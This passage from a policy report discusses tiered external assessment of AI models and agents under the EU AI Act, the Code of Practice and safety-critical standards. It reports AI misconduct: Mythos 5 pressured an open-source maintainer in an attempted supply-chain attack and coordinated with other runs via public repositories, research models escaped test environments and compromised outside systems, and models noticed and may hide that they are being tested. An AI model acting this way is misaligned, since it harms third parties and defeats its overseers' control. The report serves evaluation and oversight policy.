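*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that a fixed "intended purpose" is a poor basis for regulating agents, because agents find their own ways to reach a goal. The European Commission's draft guidelines partly address this by treating a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes those uses.

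A company also can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into several agents. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the guidelines treat agents that supply data to a decision-making system as part of that system. But the law firm notes that foreseeable misuse doesn't by itself count as an intended purpose. A provider that carefully excludes the listed uses can therefore stay outside the category even if it expects some customers to ignore the exclusion. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't be binding.

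The Commission could instead designate the underlying model as one with systemic risk. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such a designation, though the Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary". Designation would put new duties on the model's provider but not on the agent's builder. The Commission would also need enough staff to find such models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026.

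### Testing a model with the tools people will use

The European Commission's Code of Practice covers models and not systems, but it requires signatories to test a model in its expected context of use. Under Appendix 3.2, the tests must use control software and tools equivalent to those the signatory plans to use, or is considering using, with the model. They must also reflect how people already use similar models, if the signatory knows about those uses and can't rule out similar ones for its own model. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse the model.

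The same standard applies to external evaluators, so one who tested only the model, without the software around it, would usually not meet it. This is a strength of the Code because scores depend heavily on that software.

The requirement is weaker when later uses are unknown. Nobody can test a model with control software that doesn't exist yet, and a company may never learn what customers have connected to its model. For example, a customer might give the model access to a laboratory's ordering system months after release.

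A signatory must update its risk report if new tools, extra run-time compute or new integrations materially undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. If the signatory makes the change itself, it must finish a new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. If a customer makes the change, the signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" after it finds out, and the customer may already be using the agent by then.

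The model's assessors could reduce this problem by recording which tools, permissions and compute budgets they tested. The agent's assessors could then check whether it stays within those limits, much as a car company checks a reused part against the supplier's safety manual.

### When one agent becomes a team

Testing a single agent with the right tools may still not show how it behaves in a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the software tasks, each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder.

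One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

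No program could meet both targets, and the agents had to choose how much safety to give up for savings. The other software task, a news recommender, set a similar conflict between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. The table shows how much lower the teams' average safety scores were than those of single agents using the same model:

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
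| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point | 12 to 17 points |

For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, a 59-point drop means the team's program missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. But on the recommender, its teams were almost as safe as the single agent.

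Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders who worked on one part of the program were less likely to test the whole program, and those who noticed a danger were less likely to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked less well for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

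Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, with a safety lead who could change any file. This made the teams about as safe as single agents on the sepsis task, but Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points lower on the recommender.

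The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals, some for unethical projects. Teams using Opus 4.1 wrote proposals that were less ethical than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. The difference between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the other models.

The study covered only Claude models, and its software tasks forced a choice between safety and another goal, so teams may do better when they can achieve both. The study is still a strong reason not to infer a team's tier from tests of one agent. Testing the team on a different task would not be enough either, because Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on one task and the largest on the other. An assessor should test the team on the work it will do, and test it again if the company changes how responsibility is divided among the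 agents.

### Can restricted permissions justify a lower tier?

In safety-critical software, a part that serves several functions generally takes the level of the most critical one, unless engineers can show that it is isolated. Under ISO 26262, a car's entertainment software can share a processor with its braking software and keep a lower level if engineers show that it can't overwrite the braking software's memory, use up its processing time or corrupt its messages. DO-178C allows similar separation in aircraft. The software that keeps the parts separate must have at least the level of the most critical part.

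An agent could qualify for a lower tier in the same way. Suppose a hospital uses one model for two agents, one that recommends drug doses and one that sends appointment reminders. The model should have the tier that the dosing agent needs. The reminder agent could have a lower tier if it can only read the appointment list and send messages in a fixed format.

The restriction has to hold even if the model tries to get around it. A payment system that rejects sums over €50 is much better than an instruction not to spend more, which is not isolation because the model may ignore it. Nannini and colleagues likewise want limits on an agent's privileges to be enforced outside the model. By analogy with DO-178C, external assessors should examine the software that enforces the limits to the depth the higher tier requires. METR's mock attack on Anthropic's monitoring software is a good example of how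 to do this.

More capable models need stronger isolation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts findings by the UK's AI Security Institute about Anthropic's Mythos 5. During cybersecurity testing, the model attempted a real attack on the software supply chain by pressuring a volunteer who maintained an open-source project. Copies of it also used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Two agents may therefore be able to communicate even if nobody has connected them. If a company replaces an agent's model with a stronger one, the lower tier should lapse until someone retests the restrictions.

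Human approval is a weaker reason for a lower tier. IEEE allows procedural precautions to reduce an integrity level. Under the EU's draft guidelines, according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect a system's high-risk status because it can't change the system's purpose. The EU's stricter approach seems wise for agents. Boeing gave MCAS a lower rating partly because it expected pilots to step in, and someone who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day may stop checking them carefully.

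Restricting one agent doesn't justify a lower tier for its model, since another company could give the same model far more access. Permissions hardly matter for some dangers, since a model that can explain how to make a pathogen, for example, can do so without any tools.

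## Could each tier carry a fixed list of external tasks?

Each integrity level requires a list of tasks that the developer can't negotiate away. No AI scheme yet has such a list for external assessment at each of several tiers, but most of the parts needed to make one already exist. The scheme below combines some of them as an illustration. Nobody has adopted it, and a regulator could reasonably draw the boundaries elsewhere.

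### An illustrative scheme

One axis is the harm that a model's capabilities allow if somebody removes its safeguards. For hacking, the grades could be:

- Minor: the model helps an attacker no more than ordinary software does.
- Serious: it could help a skilled attacker damage one organisation.
- Severe: it solves half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.
- Extreme: it finds unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploits them without a person guiding each step.

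The severe grade comes from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for developers to adapt. The extreme grade follows OpenAI's Critical level. Biology and other risk areas would need their own descriptions, and a model would receive the highest grade it reached in any area.

The other axis is exposure, which does the job of IEEE's likelihood rating. METR lists conditions that affect a model's risk, including its tools, its number of users, a lack of oversight and contact with other AI systems. A regulator could reduce these to three grades:

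- Restricted: only staff or selected users have access, and the developer can withdraw it.
- Public: anyone can sign up, but the developer can still withdraw access.
- Hard to reverse: anyone can download the weights, or the AI can make changes to live systems.

Together the two grades give a level:

| Exposure | Minor harm | Serious | Severe | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
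| Public | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard to reverse | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Each level includes the tasks of the levels below it:

| Level | External tasks added | Choice and payment of assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the developer's grading and the evidence for it; record the version, tools and computing budget tested | Developer chooses and pays |
| 2 | Spend at least 20 working days on private tests for dangerous abilities, with the safety filters off, and on attacking the safeguards | Developer chooses from an accredited list and pays |
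| 3 | Repeat a sample of the developer's tests; look for deliberate underperformance; attack the containment and monitoring from inside, starting during training | Regulator approves the choice; developer pays |
| 4 | Work inside the company with employee-like access; have a second assessor repeat the most important tests; fine-tune open weights to be as dangerous as possible; attack any limits on an agent's permissions | Regulator chooses; an industry levy pays |

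Levels 2 and 3 are based mainly on AAL-1 and AAL-2, and the 20 days come from the EU Code. Level 4 adds work that developers have begun to allow, but does not reach AAL-3, which might not be ready.

Level 3 work starts during training because of incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the embedded work itself, but the timing of the breach supports the argument. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, goes further, saying release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Anyone who fully agreed with him would put a 4 in the cell for extreme harm and restricted access.

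### Three invented cases

A start-up trains a 40-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, many of them about computer security, and publishes the weights. Its training compute is:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The model solves 55% of the eight-hour challenges, so its harm grade is severe. That grade, combined with weights that nobody can recall, puts the model at level 4 on the grid.

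A large developer trains a frontier model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and opens it to 50 selected companies. Its hacking skills are extreme but access is restricted, so it gets level 3. A public release would raise it to level 4.

One of those 50 companies uses the frontier model to build an agent that installs fixes on a bank's live payment system. The agent starts with the model's harm grade. Restricted permissions could justify a lower grade, but this agent's job is to change an important system, so it gets level 4.

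| Case | Illustrative level | What compute thresholds require | What a developer's capability tier requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up's hacking model | 4 | No external assessment, since it is below the EU and US lines | Outside tests at the developer's discretion, if it has a policy at all |
| Frontier model | 3 | Outside tests if the developer follows the EU Code and no exemption applies; a yearly compliance audit in Illinois from 2028 if its revenue is high enough | Outside tests at the developer's discretion under a policy like OpenAI's |
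| Bank's agent | 4 | Nothing for the agent, because building it took no training | Nothing for the agent, because the tier belongs to the model |

The start-up's model gets a higher level than a model trained with more than 60 times as much compute because the large developer can cut off a customer who misuses its model and the start-up can't. The case is plausible. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that Cisco developed a new benchmark for its own open-source security models because it had no better way to measure them.

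METR's sample policy would treat the start-up more strictly than the grid does. Before releasing a model in this tier, a developer must protect the weights against most thieves and check the identity of anyone who uses the model's advanced hacking abilities. Neither precaution makes sense if anyone can download the weights, so a company following the policy could hardly publish them.

Somebody would have to notice the start-up's model before grading it, and a compute threshold would not help with that. Brundage and colleagues suggest using several thresholds together, one for general ability and others for particular dangers. For example, a law could cover any model that its developer had trained for hacking or advertised as good at it. Such a law would still miss a small model that had become good at hacking by accident.

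The bank's agent causes a different problem, because assessors may have tested the frontier model only without write access. METR's sample policy has the developer run light tests before giving a model new tools. A developer could extend this to selected users by requiring them to report plans to give the model new tools before they do so.

### What a fixed list prevents

When developers choose the test conditions, their results are hard to compare. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, complains that Anthropic has changed its methods in nearly every release since Claude 3.7. Claude 3.7's score on SWE-bench Verified covered 489 of the 500 tasks. If a model solved 300 tasks and would have failed the 11 missing ones, omitting them would raise its score from 60.0% to 61.3%. There may have been good technical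 reasons for the omission, and the difference is small, but it could move a model across a threshold. An assessor with a fixed list would have to run all 500 tasks or explain the gap.

A fixed list would also strengthen assessors' position with developers. Axios reports that some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and often share a single connection with a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, testers have to stay on a company's "good side". Brundage and colleagues add that developers sometimes update a model halfway through an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded.

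If the law guaranteed assessors a minimum amount of time and usage, and a frozen version of the model, they would not have to ask for these as favours. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as evidence against the company. In the illustrative scheme, the regulator could respond by moving the model up a level.

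### How a fixed list goes wrong

The eight-hour challenges would soon be too easy. In METR's original measurements, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If hacking skills improved at that rate, models that could just complete eight-hour challenges would be followed a year later by models that could complete 64-hour ones. The old tests would still show that the newer models were dangerous, but couldn't measure how dangerous they were. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with skills used in AI research, which are becoming harder to measure as models improve.

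Harder tests can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, using serious, unpublished flaws. He said his team would have to buy information about the flaws on a market where a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone had tested a model, as much as some AAL-2 audits cost.

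Companies also learn to pass fixed tests. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to work towards a measure once it becomes a target and neglect what it was meant to measure. They note that the US body that inspects financial auditors has repeatedly criticised auditors for box-ticking. An AI developer with a fixed list of biology questions could train its model to refuse those questions while doing little about similar ones.

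A list that permanently fixed today's level of access would also become less useful with each generation of models. Apollo Research (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have speculated in their written reasoning that they were being tested. Evaluators can look for such remarks if they can read the reasoning, but Apollo expects more capable models to be better at hiding what they have noticed.

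### Whether a safety case is better

With a safety case, the developer can fit its argument to a particular model or system. The developer of the bank's agent could concentrate on what the agent can change and how staff would reverse a bad fix, and skip questions about pathogens. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders can review such an argument by tracing the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion and looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

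But the developer writes the argument and may base it on whatever evidence it already has. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also thinks that people talk about verifying and auditing in ways the science can't yet support. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly check, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control.

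Her objection also applies to fixed lists, but more to some tasks than others. An assessor who breaks through an agent's permission limits has clearly found a fault, but one who sees no sign of a model plotting against its developer has learned much less. Minimum tasks can therefore be quite specific for hacking and permissions, while for loss of control they may have to specify mainly what assessors can see and how long they have.

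A regulator could combine the two approaches, much as DO-178C fixes objectives for aircraft software and lets applicants propose other activities for meeting them. The law would fix the questions, access, time and independence at each level. Assessors would choose the tests, using the developer's safety case to decide where to look. The developer could use its safety case to add tasks but not to remove them, and would need the regulator's approval to substitute a different method.

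For the bank's agent, one fixed question might be whether it can alter payment records. Its builder would explain the limits meant to prevent this. The assessors would then decide how to attack those limits and write down beforehand what would count as a failure. Brundage and colleagues recommend such pre-registration because it makes a bad result harder to reinterpret afterwards.

Companies could exploit the freedom to choose tests by looking for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that this will happen if standards are too flexible. They suggest an oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. In the illustrative scheme, a second assessor already does part of this at level 4, and repeating randomly chosen audits at level 3 would discourage leniency there.

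### Objections from industry

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that an early version of the EU Code was too prescriptive. It objected that giving outside evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond existing norms. It called for the Code to recognise other approaches after release, such as external research and bug bounties.

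Bug bounties are useful, but participants choose what to look for and can usually see only the released product. *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article by Holz in Science, discusses research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for disclosing this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified it. A bounty for the public version would not have helped, because the incidents involved research models.

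The position paper also proposed limiting model developers' duties to the model itself and leaving systems to other rules. This is partly right, and the illustrative scheme gives the bank's agent its own assessment, for which the agent's builder would be responsible.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the White House favours letting the industry police itself, and quotes an official who said of the companies, "These people are not 12-year-olds." Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replied that the companies' voluntary steps were good but depended on goodwill, which he did not think was enough. Developers' expertise is a good reason to have them do most of the testing, but it doesn't justify letting them decide whether anyone checks it.

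Cost is a stronger objection. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might give up on a product because they couldn't manage even a light audit. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million to train, the start-up's hacking model would have cost about $4 million at the same price per operation. An assessment costing $1 million would add a quarter to that, and a level 4 assessment would probably cost more. The levy would cover the assessor's fee, but not the staff time or the delay. Whether the burden is fair depends on the harm the model could do, and a company that publishes a capable hacking tool can't expect the same treatment as one that publishes a translation model.

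Curi also reports that some officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. A law could prevent a developer from revoking an evaluator's authority, but it could not remove these social ties.

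AEF-1, the published standard for independence, may not be strict enough. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that its employment check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore pass the check while negotiating for a job at the company being assessed. A regulator could easily ban such negotiations at every tier. Long cooling-off periods are harder to impose, because many of the people who can test frontier models learned how at the companies that build them.

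### How many assessments the field could do

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time in dedicated frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

The field has grown since, though a new headcount is harder to find than a list of organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum had eight founding members in December 2025 and twelve members by late November 2026. Demand has grown too. In September, Anthropic promised embedded evaluators employee-like access, naming METR as an example, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with four organisations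 but argues that they fall short of the access Altman promised. The four include METR and Apollo, so the companies are drawing on some of the same small teams.

A rough calculation shows what this allows. Suppose there are 300 specialists and half of their time goes into assessments, which gives 150 person-years a year. The staff time for each assessment is also an assumption:

| Level | Person-years per assessment | Assessments possible if specialists did nothing else |
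|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 300 |
| 3 | 2 | 75 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 |

Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027. If ten of them were at each of these levels, they would need 5 + 20 + 80 = 105 person-years. The remaining 45 person-years would cover five agents at level 4. The specialists could just about assess the largest models, but not the agents companies build on them. The real limit is tighter because a biologist can't do the work of a hacker, and government staff work for their own governments.

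AI can't yet design the evaluations that assessors lack. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models may still save assessors time by running tests that people have designed.

Other people could do some of the work. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that technical talent is not what is missing, and that the FRONTIER Act, with its compulsory audits, would turn independent verification into a field of its own. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers to take part in audits. They also describe ordinary security testing as mature and widely used. In cases like the bank's agent, much of the level 4 work consists of trying to break through permission limits, and an experienced security tester could do that after some training in how models misbehave.

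A new law can help the auditing field grow by creating demand, but Brundage and colleagues warn that requiring too much too soon encourages auditors to churn out poor work. A regulator could first require assessments for models at levels 3 and 4 and for agents in services such as banking and electricity, leaving level 2 voluntary until there are enough accredited assessors. The level 1 check on the grading would have to start at once, because the deeper levels depend on it.
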